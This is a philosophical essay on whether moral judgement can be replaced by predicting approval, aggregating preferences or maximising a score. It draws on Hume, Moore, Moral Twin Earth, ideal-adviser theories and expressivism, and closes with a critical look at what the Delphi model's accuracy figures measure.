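# Can moral judgement be replaced by predicting or optimising what people prefer?

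## What is claimed, and three ways of replacing a moral judgement

A moral judgement is a conclusion about what should be done, based on reasons that the person judging can state and take responsibility for. Hospitals, governments and software developers often replace it with a forecast of what people will approve of, a tally of what people want, or a number to maximise, all of which are easier to work with. Many philosophers hold that this replaces the moral question with a different one and that something is lost, especially where death, dignity, care or trust is at stake. Others think it is an improvement, because unaided judgement is inconsistent and hard to check.

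A hospital team is treating a dying patient. He is eighty-one and unconscious, his lungs and kidneys have failed, and machines have done the work of both for three weeks. The doctors give him one chance in fifty of leaving the hospital. His daughter wants treatment to continue, his son wants it to stop, and another patient needs the bed. The team meets to decide what it should do. It could instead ask a different question and let the answer determine what it does.

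### Three replacements

The team could predict what people would say is right and pick the option with the highest forecast approval. Suppose the team uses a survey, or a computer model trained on thousands of past verdicts, to forecast that 78 per cent of people would call it right to stop (all the figures in this example are made up). Even if the forecast is perfectly accurate, it is a descriptive claim, about what is so, whereas "we should stop" is a normative claim, about what should be so. The two are easy to confuse because descriptive claims can contain moral words. "Most people think the team should stop" contains the word "should", but it only describes what most people think.

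The team could instead satisfy the preferences of the people the decision affects. A preference is a ranking of one option over another, which people show by choosing or state when asked. What someone prefers can differ from what they think is right. For example, the daughter may want her father kept alive for her own sake and admit that this isn't kind to him. Economists represent preferences with a utility function, which gives each option a number so that *u*(*x*) is greater than *u*(*y*) exactly when the person prefers *x* to *y*. When outcomes are uncertain, the usual version weights each outcome's number by the probability of that outcome.

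The problem arises when the team has to add several people's numbers together. Suppose, leaving the waiting patient aside, that the father's past remarks suggest 0 for continuing and 3 for stopping, the daughter's numbers are 2 and 0, and the son's are 0 and 1. Continuing gets 2 in total and stopping gets 4, so the team stops. Multiplying the daughter's numbers by five would not change the preferences they describe, since she would still rank everything in the same order and accept the same gambles, but continuing would then win by 10 to 4. The team cannot tell from her choices which version to use. It could adopt a convention, such as counting everyone's best option as 1 and worst as 0. Stopping would then win by 2 to 1, but the son's mild wish would count as much as his father's own. Somebody has to decide whether that is fair, and they cannot do so from the preferences alone.

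Finally, the team could maximise a score. A metric is a number that stands for something valued and that people use to compare options, and optimisation means choosing the option that scores highest. Suppose the metric is expected years of life. Continuing offers the man a one-in-fifty chance of perhaps three more years, or 0.06 of a year. If the bed would raise the other patient's chance of survival from 60 to 80 per cent, and she would live another twenty years if she survived, giving it to her adds four expected years. Stopping therefore scores much higher, and the calculation takes no account of anyone's wishes. Most metrics are also proxies, meaning that they stand in for something harder to measure. A hospital that tracks survival at thirty days counts the patient who goes home and the patient who never wakes as equal successes, and it can improve the figure without helping its patients.

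With these numbers a team could reach the same decision by all three routes, but that is partly luck. If the man had always said he wanted everything tried, his 3 would count towards continuing. The preferences would then favour continuing by 5 to 1, while the life-years would be unchanged.

Maximising a score resembles consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall outcome. But a consequentialist may deny that any available metric captures what makes an outcome good, and may reach her verdicts by judgement and defend them in argument. A bare metric also contains no constraints, which are moral limits on what anyone may do to a person even when crossing them would bring a better total. If killing the man tonight would free the bed a day sooner, the expected life-years go up. A programmer can prohibit the killing by having the computer maximise the score only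 over options outside a forbidden set, but someone then has to decide, without help from the score, what belongs in that set.

### Three claims that people run together

People who object to these replacements tend to raise several objections at once. These involve at least three separate claims, and support for one may be irrelevant to another.

One claim is that "should" does not mean anything about preferences, predictions or scores. The way people argue supports this. Two doctors can agree on every figure, including who wants what and how many would approve, and still disagree about whether to stop treatment, without either of them misusing a word. David Hume and G. E. Moore are the usual starting points for this argument. The claim would be undermined by a successful account of "should" in terms of preferences, probably idealised ones, which showed that anything the doctors still disagreed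 about was a further fact about what people want. Even a model that forecast public approval without error would not be evidence for or against the claim.

Another claim is that predictions and preferences are poor evidence of what is right. Accuracy matters a great deal here. The claim gains support if people's answers change when a question is reworded, if their preferences rest on false beliefs they would give up on learning the facts, or if majorities have confidently approved of things that nearly everyone now condemns. It loses support if a forecast or formula does better than the people who would otherwise decide. Because the claim depends on this comparison, it may be true for decisions about dying patients but false for decisions about parking permits. It is also hard to test, because counting the errors in predictions or preferences requires an independent view of which answers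 were right. Usually the best option is to look at cases where careful people agree, or at faults that everyone admits are faults, such as inconsistency and false beliefs.

The claim about role is that a verdict of this kind has to come from someone who gives reasons for it and answers for it afterwards. The son may accept that stopping was correct and still reasonably object if the only explanation he gets is that the number came out that way. Cases like his support the claim. Decisions that people rightly leave to a procedure with no judge, such as a lottery among patients with equal need, count against it. Under this claim, the team may still consult a forecast or a score. A doctor meets the requirement if she thinks about the number, adopts the conclusion as her own and explains it to the family, but not if she would have signed whatever came out. The two cases can be hard to tell apart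 from outside.

Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others. "The barometer is falling" does not mean "a storm is coming", but sailors did well to watch the barometer. Someone might similarly think that approval ratings are a good guide to what is right, though not the same thing, and see no need for a judge either. That person accepts the claim about meaning and rejects the other two. The claim about role could also stand alone. In a criminal trial, whether the defendant fired the gun is an ordinary descriptive question, and some instrument might determine this more reliably than twelve jurors can, yet many people would still want a court to give the verdict. And someone who thinks that "should" simply means "what people would want if they knew all the facts" can agree that surveys of people who do not know the facts are poor evidence of what they would want if they did.

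### From Weber to Weizenbaum

The worry that calculation crowds out judgement is older than the computer. Early in the twentieth century the German sociologist Max Weber described four types of social action, two of them rational. In instrumentally rational action a person weighs ends, means and side effects against one another, and uses her expectations of how things and other people will behave as means to what she wants. In value-rational action she does what duty, honour, loyalty or faith demands, for its own sake and whatever the prospects of success. Weber did not expect to find either type pure, and he allowed for mixtures in which a person chooses between ends by her values and then calculates the means. But he also described a person who declines to choose between conflicting ends by her values, takes them all as given wants and ranks them by urgency, which is very nearly the second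 of the hospital team's replacements. He added that absolute values always look irrational from the instrumental standpoint, and more so the more unconditionally someone holds them. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, took up a related contrast in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, subtitled *From Judgment to Calculation*. He had written ELIZA, a 1960s program that in its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist in conversation. Berry (2023), in *The Limits of Computation*, finds the influence of the political theorist Hannah Arendt in Weizenbaum's book, which quotes her on policy-makers who prided themselves on being rational and who "did not judge; they calculated".

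Short accounts of Weizenbaum blur which of the three claims he was making. According to a summary on a research site, Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he wanted to keep important decisions from computers because they will always lack compassion and wisdom. That sounds like a claim about evidence, since a judge without wisdom will presumably judge badly. But in a passage that Berry quotes, Weizenbaum grants that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and may even get some of them right, but only "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". So he objects even where the computer may be right. Part of his reason, which he had given four years earlier, is the claim about role or something close to it. When no human is responsible for a machine's output, he wrote, there is no theory to disagree with and no basis on which to challenge the result.

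Weizenbaum held to this position after the Stanford computer scientist John McCarthy wrote a hostile review of the book. McCarthy could not see what was wrong with psychotherapy by machine if it cured people. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) repeated that he saw no limit in principle on how intelligent a computer could become, though he thought its intelligence would remain alien to some range of human affairs. He replied that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and he feared that a patient treated by a computer would come to regard himself as a mere object. Unlike his argument about responsibility, this is a forecast about patients, and evidence from patients could prove it wrong. Weizenbaum offered it as a belief and cited no observations for it.

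### The case for explicit measures

There are serious arguments for replacing moral judgement with a formula, and some apply directly to the hospital. Two teams may make different decisions about the same patient, and so may the same team on different days. A doctor's verdict may depend on how tired she is, or on whether the family is rich or polite, without her knowing it. A written formula gives the same answer for the same inputs. Anyone can read its weights and test whether the patient's income made a difference by changing that detail and running the formula again, which nobody can do with a doctor's conscience.

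Bruce Buchanan, another Stanford computer scientist, made part of this case against Weizenbaum at the time, in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum’s Computer Power and Human Reason* (Buchanan, 1976). He summarised the book as arguing that it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons, and that computers can never fully understand human problems because they must ignore whatever in human experience language cannot describe. From these premises, on Buchanan's summary, Weizenbaum concludes that it is wrong to use computers to deal with human affairs. Buchanan thought the first premise much harder to apply than it looks, since people sometimes ought to be anonymous, as in voting. He also objected that the argument, pushed far enough, implies that the worst human decision-maker is better qualified than the best possible program, which he did not find credible.

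Weizenbaum wanted scientists to renounce some kinds of research outright, and had asked why such a refusal should need explaining at all. Buchanan's sharpest point was his reply that assuming one's own decisions need no justification is as mad as treating people as objects. Other people cannot hear someone's inner voice, so they have no particular reason to feel safer because he has consulted it. This seems right, and anyone who holds the claim about role should accept it. If a doctor tells the son only that she knows they should stop, she gives him no more justification than he got from the number.

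Buchanan's own remedy was a program that can show its reasoning from the problem to the solution and that people can question about its assumptions. The manager using it would have to understand it and be willing to overrule it. This would largely meet the demand for reasons, but the manager would still have to answer for the decision, so the program would not really replace judgement. His review also gives no measurements of how biased or inconsistent human judges are, and the claim about evidence depends on a comparison with them.

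How far anyone can inspect an explicit measure depends on its form. A formula with four weights fits on a page, but the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, another reviewer who thought the book overdone, expected hard problems to need programs too complex for any human author to write out in detail. Lederberg (1976) wrote that people might then solve problems without understanding how, and that they should not trust such a program merely because they trusted its design. It would be one more experiment, "to be validated only by experience". He said much the same of politics. He also thought that compassion and judgement draw on a lifetime of being human, a view related to the argument that a judge needs something at stake, and that moral decisions should remain a human responsibility.

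Validation by experience is a sensible standard for a forecast. If the program predicts survival, deaths and discharges will show how good it is, and if it predicts approval, a later survey will. But if the hospital takes the output as the answer to what it should do, there is no later event to check it against. Someone has to go through the decisions and judge whether they were right. A defender of the formula can accept this and say that the judging need only happen once. A committee could think hard about the weights, test them on old cases and publish them, and the hospital could then follow them without exception, because exceptions allow favouritism. Hospitals that fear favouritism have reason to like this proposal, but it serves patients badly when the committee never thought of their circumstances. If the patient's daughter is on a flight that lands tomorrow morning, and the formula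 doesn't account for saying goodbye, somebody at the bedside will have to decide whether to wait for her.

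## Can "should" be defined by what people want or would want?

The claim that "should" is not another way of talking about preferences, predictions or scores is easier to test on a small decision than on a dying patient. Nadia's friend Tom died last spring. A week earlier he had asked her to burn his notebooks without reading them, and she promised, with nobody else listening. Tom's sister would love to have the notebooks, Nadia is curious about them, and no living person wants her to burn them. Suppose that 70 per cent of people, on hearing the story, would say she may keep them. Should she burn them? A reduction of "should" would explain the answer wholly in terms of facts like these about what people want or would say.

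### Hume's gap and Prior's tea-drinkers

In his *Treatise* of 1739, David Hume complained that writers on morals begin with statements using "is" and "is not", then switch to "ought" without warning. He thought "ought" expressed a new relation, and that these writers owed the reader an explanation of how it follows from the others. Later philosophers developed this complaint into Hume's Law, the claim that purely descriptive premises never entail a normative conclusion. For example, "No living person wants Nadia to burn the notebooks" does not entail "Nadia should not burn them". The inference needs another premise, such as "people should do whatever the living want", which is itself normative.

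In 1960 the New Zealand logician Arthur Prior published an apparent refutation of Hume's Law, using only elementary logic. Pigden (2025) gives a simple version in *Barriers to Entailment*, his review of a book by the philosopher Gillian Russell. From "tea-drinking is common in England" it follows that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot, because "either A or B" follows from A whatever B is. Hume's Law seems to fail whether or not that either-or sentence is normative. If it is, a descriptive premise has entailed a normative conclusion. If it isn't, then it and "tea-drinking is not common in England" are both descriptive, and together they entail that all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

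Most defenders of the law took this as a reason to state it more carefully. Russell, in *How to Prove Hume's Law*, uses a set of possible worlds, one of them actual, and a smaller set *S* of "superb" worlds, in which everything is as it ought to be. "It ought to be that *p*" is true when *p* holds in every world in *S*. Choosing a different *S* while keeping the worlds and everything that happens in them fixed changes only the moral standards. Russell counts a sentence as normative if such a change can turn it from true to false. By this test, "Nadia ought to burn the notebooks" is normative and "Nadia's friend is dead" is not.

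Her theorem is that descriptive premises entail a normative conclusion only if their truth guarantees that the conclusion holds whichever worlds are superb. To prove it, suppose the premises are true in some model and changing *S* would make the conclusion false. The premises are descriptive, so they stay true after the change. The changed model then has true premises and a false conclusion, so the argument is invalid.

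Prior's either-or sentence counts as normative on this test, but the argument for it falls under the exception because, as long as tea-drinking is common in England, the sentence is true whatever the standards are. In the other half of his dilemma, the either-or sentence is a premise, so the premises are not all descriptive and the law does not apply.

The exception also covers a more interesting case, which George Mavrodes raised in 1964. If "ought" implies "can", then "Nadia cannot burn the notebooks", perhaps because a flood has carried them off, entails that it is not the case that she ought to. Russell explains that this descriptive fact settles a normative question because if no possible world contains the burning, no choice of superb worlds can contain it either. Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, uses a similar case, in which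 "A is necessary" entails "A is obligatory", to show that Hume's Law is simply false. Either way, facts about what is possible can rule out an option for Nadia, but facts about what people want leave her free to burn the notebooks or keep them.

The theorem does not refute definitions of "should", though. Pigden had earlier defended Hume's Law as one instance of a general feature of logic, and Russell quotes his companion example that "conclusions concerning hedgehogs cannot be logically derived from hedgehog-free premises", from which nobody infers that hedgehogs lie outside nature. Someone who thinks that "should" means "people would want" will say that Russell's models separate the two only because they interpret the words independently, as a badly built model might do with "bachelor" and "unmarried". The anti-reductionist therefore needs an argument against the definition itself.

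### Moore's open question

G. E. Moore offered one in *Principia Ethica* (1903). He wrote about "good", but the argument carries over to "should":

1. If "she should do it" meant the same as "people want her to do it", then the question "people want her to do it, but should she?" would answer itself for anyone who understood the words.
2. The question does not answer itself.
3. So the two sentences differ in meaning.
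4. So the fact that she should do it is not the fact that people want her to.

The wording of "He is a bachelor, but is he married?" already gives the answer, but the wording of Nadia's question doesn't, and she could still ask it after reading the survey.

Critics have attacked every step except the third, which follows from the first two. William Frankena objected that the second step assumes what Moore had to prove, because someone who accepts the definition will say that the question is closed and only feels open. The first step is also doubtful. Mathematicians often surprise people who know a definition well by proving what follows from it, so a correct definition of "should" might be unobvious too. These objections weaken the argument but don't quite refute it, because anyone who proposes a definition still has to explain why competent speakers keep finding the question open.

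The most influential reply accepts that the meanings differ but holds that the words could still refer to the same thing. Someone who understands the word "water" can still ask whether water is H2O, and it is. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued in the 1970s that "water" refers to whatever substance people have in fact been using the word for, which chemists discovered to be H2O. Richard Boyd extended the idea to moral words, arguing that "good" refers to whichever natural property causally regulates how people use it. David Brink suggested that this property has to do with meeting human needs, wants and capacities. If they are right, research could show that what Nadia should do is a fact about satisfying people.

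Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons answered with a thought experiment. Putnam had imagined Twin Earth, where the clear liquid in the lakes, which the locals call "water", has a different chemical make-up, XYZ. If a visitor from Earth says "water is H2O" and a local denies it, they aren't disagreeing, because they are talking about different liquids. Horgan and Timmons imagined a Moral Twin Earth. They supposed that properties described by a consequentialist theory regulate the use of "should" on Earth, while properties described by a theory of duties regulate it on Moral Twin Earth. Suppose an Earthling says that Nadia should not burn the notebooks, because burning them benefits nobody, and a Twin Earthling says that she should, because she promised. On Boyd's theory they may both be right, each about a different property. But they seem to disagree, and they would surely start arguing.

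Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, tell the story with Martians. They call a theory chauvinistic if it ties a word's meaning so tightly to one group's standards that it rules out real disagreement with outsiders. They argue that the problem also arises between humans. Their example is Putnam's description of his disagreement with a colleague, whom they identify as Robert Nozick. Nozick thought all government welfare spending morally impermissible. Both men were well informed and had thought hard about the question. If different properties regulated their uses of "wrong", the theory would imply that they never contradicted each other, which is hard to believe.

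The argument relies on intuitions about how to translate the words of imaginary people, and Horgan and Timmons, in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*, defend those intuitions against a 2013 attempt to debunk them. A naturalist can also reply that disagreement doesn't require shared meanings. If one person sets out to burn the notebooks and another to save them, they disagree whatever words they use. This seems correct, but it concedes a lot, because the disagreement is now about what to do, and finding out which property each word names will not settle it. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) takes the point further. A visitor who knows both what she should do and what she "should" do in the Twin Earth sense still has to choose which of the two to follow, and she would have to choose even if Boyd were right about what the words refer to.

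### What a better-informed self would want

The crudest version of the idea defines "should" by what people actually want. People sometimes want things because they are tired or have the facts wrong. In Peter Railton's example, a dehydrated traveller craves milk, which would make him worse. A version of him that knew his condition would want him to want clear liquids instead. Serious attempts to define "should" by wants therefore use what a person would want if they were better informed or improved in similar ways.

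Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact, imagines each one vividly, has no favourites or distorting passions, is consistent and is otherwise normal. Later ideal-adviser theories say that what you should do depends on what an improved version of you would want you to do. Railton used such an adviser to define a person's own good, and explained moral rightness by what would be rational if everyone's interests counted equally. David Lewis argued in 1989 that a value is something we would desire to desire if we had imagined it as fully as possible. Michael Smith argued in 1994 that people have reason to do what their fully rational selves would want them to do in their actual circumstances, and that all fully rational people would end up wanting the same thing for any given circumstances.

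These theories handle Nadia's case better than the survey does. Her adviser knows what Tom was afraid of, whether he would have changed his mind, and how the sister would feel on learning, years later, that he had wanted the notebooks destroyed. If that adviser still wanted Nadia to burn them, most people would take that seriously as a reason to do it.

The problem is the phrase "fully rational". If it means only that the adviser has all the facts and makes no mistakes in working out how to get what she wants, then an adviser who never cared about promises could tell Nadia to go ahead and read. We could then ask Moore's question again, this time about whether Nadia should do what the adviser wants. If "fully rational" means instead that the adviser gives promises the weight they deserve, the definition relies on the "should" it was meant to explain, because the weight they deserve is the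 weight she should give them.

Smith answered that rationality also requires desires to form a coherent and unified whole, and that one can test for this without first deciding which acts are right. He did not claim to have removed every normative word from the analysis. But his theory depends heavily on his prediction that fully rational people would converge, and he accepted that if they wouldn't, there would be no reasons of the kind he described. There is little evidence for convergence. The Martians are meant to be a population that reflects perfectly and still reaches a different moral theory from ours. Lewis thought that if people's dispositions differed, nothing would strictly deserve the name "value", but something might deserve it well enough for ordinary purposes.

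Another difficulty is that the adviser's wants may not suit the person she advises. Smith discussed a squash player who has just lost badly and is furious. His fully rational self would calmly cross the court and shake hands, but if the real man went over, he would hit his opponent with the racquet. Smith concluded that the player should take his ideal self's advice about his actual situation, including his temper, rather than imitate his ideal self. That advice would presumably be to leave the court.

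That solves the squash player's problem but perhaps not Nadia's. Tom asked that nobody read the notebooks, and an adviser with full information knows every word in them. She may want to save them because she loves what they say, but that wish would depend on knowledge Nadia promised not to acquire. Critics add that an adviser who had imagined every possible life might see an ordinary life as people see the prospect of severe brain damage, and not want it to continue. Defenders can require the adviser to care about the person she advises, or to ignore information that the person has a duty not to use. Both requirements seem sensible, but choosing them depends on already knowing what a good adviser should care about.

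### Jackson's argument from supervenience

Frank Jackson attempted a reduction without describing an adviser. In *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998), he starts from supervenience, the principle that there is no moral difference without a descriptive one. If two possible worlds are alike in every descriptive respect, including who promised what to whom, then Nadia cannot be obliged to burn the notebooks in one and free to keep them in the other. Nearly everyone in the debate accepts this principle.

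Imagine a list of complete descriptive accounts, one for each right act in every possible world, covering the act and its surroundings. The list, *D*₁, *D*₂, *D*₃ and so on, is probably endless. Every right act fits one of these descriptions because of how the list was made, and supervenience ensures that any act fitting one of them is right. So, necessarily, an act is right if and only if it is *D*₁ or *D*₂ or *D*₃ and so on. Jackson then added the premise that if two predicates necessarily apply to exactly the same things, they pick out one property. It follows that rightness is a descriptive property, though an extremely complicated one.

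Opponents of the argument usually attack the added premise. Necessarily, a triangle has equal sides if and only if it has equal angles, but having equal sides seems to be a different property from having equal angles. Jackson replied that they are one property represented in two ways. This dispute is hard to settle, and it is more about metaphysics than ethics. Supervenience itself is compatible with Hume's Law. As Pigden points out, a statement that links certain descriptive facts to a moral one may be necessarily true without being a truth of logic, and Hume's Law concerns only what follows by logic.

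The argument shows at most that moral facts depend on descriptive facts of some sort, and facts about what people want are only one sort. Another woman could be in Nadia's position except that she never promised anything. Everyone alive could want the same things in both cases, so that a survey would produce the same figures. It would still be natural to think that Nadia has a reason, which the other woman lacks, to burn the notebooks. If so, the moral difference comes from something other than the actual wants of the living. A reductionist could reply that the two women's ideal advisers would want different things. That may well be right, but it brings back the problems with ideal advisers.

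### Saying "should" as making a plan

Expressivists think the search for a matching fact is misguided. Allan Gibbard, who developed the view most fully in *Thinking How to Live* (2003), held that judging that someone should do something is, roughly, planning to do it if you are ever in their position. When Nadia concludes that she should burn the notebooks, she is deciding what to do rather than describing anyone's wants, including her own.

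This explains a lot with few assumptions. Moore's question stays open because someone can agree on every fact and still be undecided about what to do. The Earthling and the Twin Earthling disagree because one plans to keep the notebooks if she is ever in Nadia's place, the other plans to burn them, and the two plans can't both be carried out in that situation. Supervenience becomes a condition on usable plans. People have to identify situations by their descriptive features, so Nadia couldn't follow a plan that required one thing here and another in a descriptively identical case. McPherson's survey of the semantic objections to moral realism begins with how opponents of realism adopted Moore's argument for their own purposes.

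However, Hume's Law does not give expressivists further support. Pigden observes that similar barriers exist elsewhere, and Russell proves them by the same method. Premises about particular things do not entail a general claim, and premises about the past do not entail a claim about the future, with exceptions like those in the moral case. No one concludes from this that statements about the future aren't true or false, so the gap between "is" and "ought" gives no reason to think that "ought" sentences state no facts.

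The standard objection to expressivism is that it struggles to explain more complicated sentences. Someone with no plan to burn anything can sensibly say, "If Nadia should burn the notebooks, then she should not lend them to Tom's sister first," and expressivists must explain what that person is expressing. Gibbard paired each way the world might be with a complete plan for every situation, and treated a sentence as ruling out some of the pairs. "Nadia should burn them" rules out the pairs whose plan is not to burn them in her position. The "if" sentence rules out only the pairs whose plan is to burn the notebooks and lend them first. If someone accepts both sentences, every remaining pair has a plan that excludes lending them first, which is the conclusion ordinary logic would give. Philosophers still dispute whether this explains why the plans conflict or just assumes that they do.

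Another difficulty for expressivism is that people fail to do what they think they should. Nadia may sincerely conclude that she should burn the notebooks and then sit down and read them. Gibbard could say that one part of her plans to burn them and loses control to another part, but someone might reasonably describe her as judging that she should burn them while planning to read them. Even if expressivism is wrong about what "should" means, it draws attention to something that definitions in terms of wants tend to leave out. Nadia has to act, and a complete description of people's preferences does not by itself make her do anything.

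### Forecasting your own decision

Nadia might hope to predict what she will decide instead of deliberating. She knows she has opened other people's letters before, and a friend who knows her well would put the chance that she reads the notebooks at 80 per cent. Could she adopt that estimate and treat the matter as settled?

Stuart Hampshire argued in the 1950s, in work with H. L. A. Hart, that Nadia could not settle what to do by predicting what she will do. Someone who says, on the basis of her past behaviour, that she will probably do something either has not yet decided to do it or regards it as something that will happen to her and is not up to her. Richard Moran made a related point in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), using Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to stop. If the gambler, at the gaming table, treats his resolution only as psychological evidence of what he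 will do, it gives him no support, because whether he gambles still depends on whether he stands by it. Similarly, "I'll probably read them" might be a true report about Nadia without answering her question about what to do.

Isaac Levi defended a stronger thesis, that someone choosing between options should not assign probabilities to them at all. Wlodek Rabinowicz criticised it in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?* (2002), and Levi replied in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007) with an argument about betting. Suppose Nadia prefers burning the notebooks to reading them, and someone offers her a bet that pays 10 if she burns them. She can combine either act with taking or refusing the bet. Burning them and taking the bet at a price of 9 leaves her 1 better off than burning them and refusing it, and she also gains at any other price below 10. So her fair price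 for the bet is 10. If her betting rate measures her degree of belief, she is certain that she will burn the notebooks. But then reading them is no longer a serious possibility for her, and she has nothing left to choose between. Levi thought that a theory of choice on which only the best option is ever available would be useless, and that the way to avoid this is for her to have no such probabilities while she deliberates.

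Rabinowicz objected that being ready to burn the notebooks and take the bet, as a package, doesn't mean being ready to take the bet by itself. If Nadia isn't sure she will burn them, she might sensibly refuse the bet. Levi answered that in that case she doesn't fully control what she does, so she is predicting and no longer deliberating. He conceded that an agent can have these probabilities without contradicting herself, and that his argument applies only if they are the same thing as her betting rates. But he maintained that they are of no use in deciding.

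Alan Hájek rejects even this. *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (Hájek 2016) answers the main arguments for the thesis and suggests several uses for such probabilities. Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, quote two of his objections: it would be odd for Nadia's estimate to vanish when she starts deliberating and reappear when she finishes, and odder still if her friend could have an estimate and she could not, since she has more evidence about her own will. They find such a gap ordinary. For example, Miss Marple was 75 per cent confident before lunch that the butler did it, but she has since found new evidence and is still thinking it over. It would be misleading to report her as 75 per cent confident now, although a constable who hasn't seen the evidence may still have an estimate. Liu and Price allow that much of the dispute depends on how broadly one uses a word like "credence",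 which seems fair.

The most direct challenge to the idea that deciding and predicting exclude each other comes from David Velleman, who argued in *Practical Reflection* (1989) that an intention is a kind of belief. In deciding to burn the notebooks, Nadia comes to expect that she will, and this expectation makes itself true, because people want to understand what they are doing and so tend to do what they expect of themselves. Her past conduct does not dictate the prediction, since she would have been right whichever of the two expectations she had formed. So Velleman's theory does not allow her to settle the matter by adopting her friend's estimate of 80 per cent. The theory may also give habit too much influence. If Nadia always gives in to curiosity, reading the notebooks is the act that best fits her understanding of herself, but that is hardly a reason to read them.

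The 80 per cent forecast is still useful to Nadia. Once she has decided to keep the promise, it can help her work out how. If she knows that she is likely to give in, she has a good reason to burn the notebooks tonight, or to ask someone less curious to do it. The first-person argument applies only to someone predicting her own choice. It does not prevent Nadia from predicting what other people would approve of, or her friend from predicting what she will do. A hospital team that consults a forecast of public opinion isn't making the mistake that Hampshire described, but it would be if it commissioned a forecast of its own decision and relied on that instead of deciding.

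### From what people would want to what they do want

The arguments against reducing "should" to facts about what people want are weaker than their reputation suggests. Hume's Law doesn't exclude a definition of "should", and Moore's argument allows the two to be identical even if the meanings of the words don't reveal it. Moral Twin Earth is a stronger objection, but it relies on contested intuitions. A reduction to what people would want under ideal conditions could still be correct, but that wouldn't justify replacing moral judgement with a survey.

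Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, consider what happens when engineers infer how a machine should behave from people's actual behaviour. In one of their examples, a robotic wheelchair learned to travel among pedestrians by watching them, and it kept to the right because they did. On a crowded New York pavement, they suggest, it might have learned to jostle, so the good result depended on somebody choosing well-behaved people for it to watch. The inference becomes valid if engineers add the premise that machines ought to reflect observed human preferences and values. Kim and colleagues reject that premise because most people cheat a little and whole societies have condoned slavery.

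An ideal-adviser theorist would also reject that premise. On Railton's or Smith's account, what people want today matters to the extent that they would still want it for themselves if they knew the facts and had corrected their mistakes. An actual preference can be evidence of that, and sometimes very good evidence. For example, nobody needs to appeal to an idealised self to establish that a man with a broken leg wants the pain to stop. How good the evidence is depends on the subject and on what respondents had been told, so it has to be checked in each case. This applies equally to Delphi, a computer model trained to predict what people call wrong, and to surveys that ask the public how to allocate kidneys.

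Researchers can get closer to what people would want by giving them more information and asking again. But someone has to choose which facts to supply and when to stop, and those choices can change the answer. The 70 per cent who would let Nadia keep the notebooks heard a short version of the story, and they might answer differently if they knew what Tom was afraid of. His sister also wants the notebooks, and she might change her mind if someone told her that he had asked for them to be burned.

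## Delphi: a model trained to predict what people call wrong

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI put a program called Delphi on a public website. Visitors typed a short description of an act and got back a brief moral verdict. Delphi rated "helping a friend" as good and "helping a friend spread fake news" as bad. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) reports more than four million queries. Delphi is a working version of the hospital team's first replacement for moral judgement, a forecast of what people would say is right.

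The developers started from a version of T5, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), that had already been trained further on common-sense questions. They then trained it on 1.7 million moral judgements, which they called the Commonsense Norm Bank. Each item pairs a short statement or description of an act with people's response to it, such as "it's rude", and training raises the probability that the model produces that response. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes the people who made the judgements as mostly educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. They made fewer than 1.7 million separate judgements, because software created many of the items by altering others. For example, it changed "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" to "it is rude to protect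 the feelings of others", with disagreement as the correct response.

Delphi handled small changes of context well. It labelled killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. The developers wrote 259 situations to test this, and whenever added context shifted people's verdicts in one direction, Delphi's shifted the same way.

### What 92.8 per cent measures

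Delphi's best-known result is a score of 92.8 per cent on examples it had not seen in training, against 79.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4. Jiang and colleagues had each model write verdicts on 1,000 of these examples and asked three new crowdworkers whether each verdict was plausible. The score is the share of verdicts that a majority of the three accepted, although Jiang and colleagues introduce it as the rate at which Delphi matched the original crowdworkers' labels. Experiments on the size of the training set, which appear to use automatic scoring against those labels, give a similar figure of 93.2 per cent, so the difference may not matter much in practice. Neither figure measures how often Delphi was right about what anyone should do.

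The comparison with GPT-4 is also less one-sided than it looks, because part of Delphi's lead probably comes from its training on this kind of question and answer. GPT-4's prompt included no examples of the task. The older GPT-3 scored 60.2 per cent without examples and 82.8 per cent with some, which is higher than GPT-4's score.

The labels cover much besides morality. Delphi called it "bad" to drink soy milk if you are allergic to soy, which is health advice. In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) gave Delphi 16 descriptions of behaviour that people find odd but harmless, such as putting ketchup all over a chicken Caesar salad, and it labelled 11 of them as wrong. A high score therefore means that Delphi predicts several kinds of disapproval well, mostly in everyday situations.

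### Human rights and the word "should"

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether Delphi's answers gave everyone the same rights. They combined 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 descriptions of people to make 8,094 prompts, such as "poor people have the right to own property". They counted every departure from the declaration as an error caused by bias. Delphi made errors on 1.3 per cent of the prompts. The rate was 6.07 per cent for groups defined by socioeconomic status, including poor and homeless people, and zero for groups defined by gender or sexual orientation.

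The developers then changed the wording to "poor people *should* have the right to own property", and errors fell to 0.2 per cent, or about 16 prompts. They suggest the model had learned people's aspirations to avoid bias.

Part of the fall may come from an ambiguity in the original wording. "Homeless people have the right to equal pay" can mean that they are entitled to it or that they actually get it. Someone who denies that they get it may be complaining about injustice. Some of the original errors may therefore not have been moral errors, and the version with "should" is the better test of Delphi's moral output. The developers call the two wordings the "current world" and the "ideal world", which fits this reading, but they still count disagreement with either as bias.

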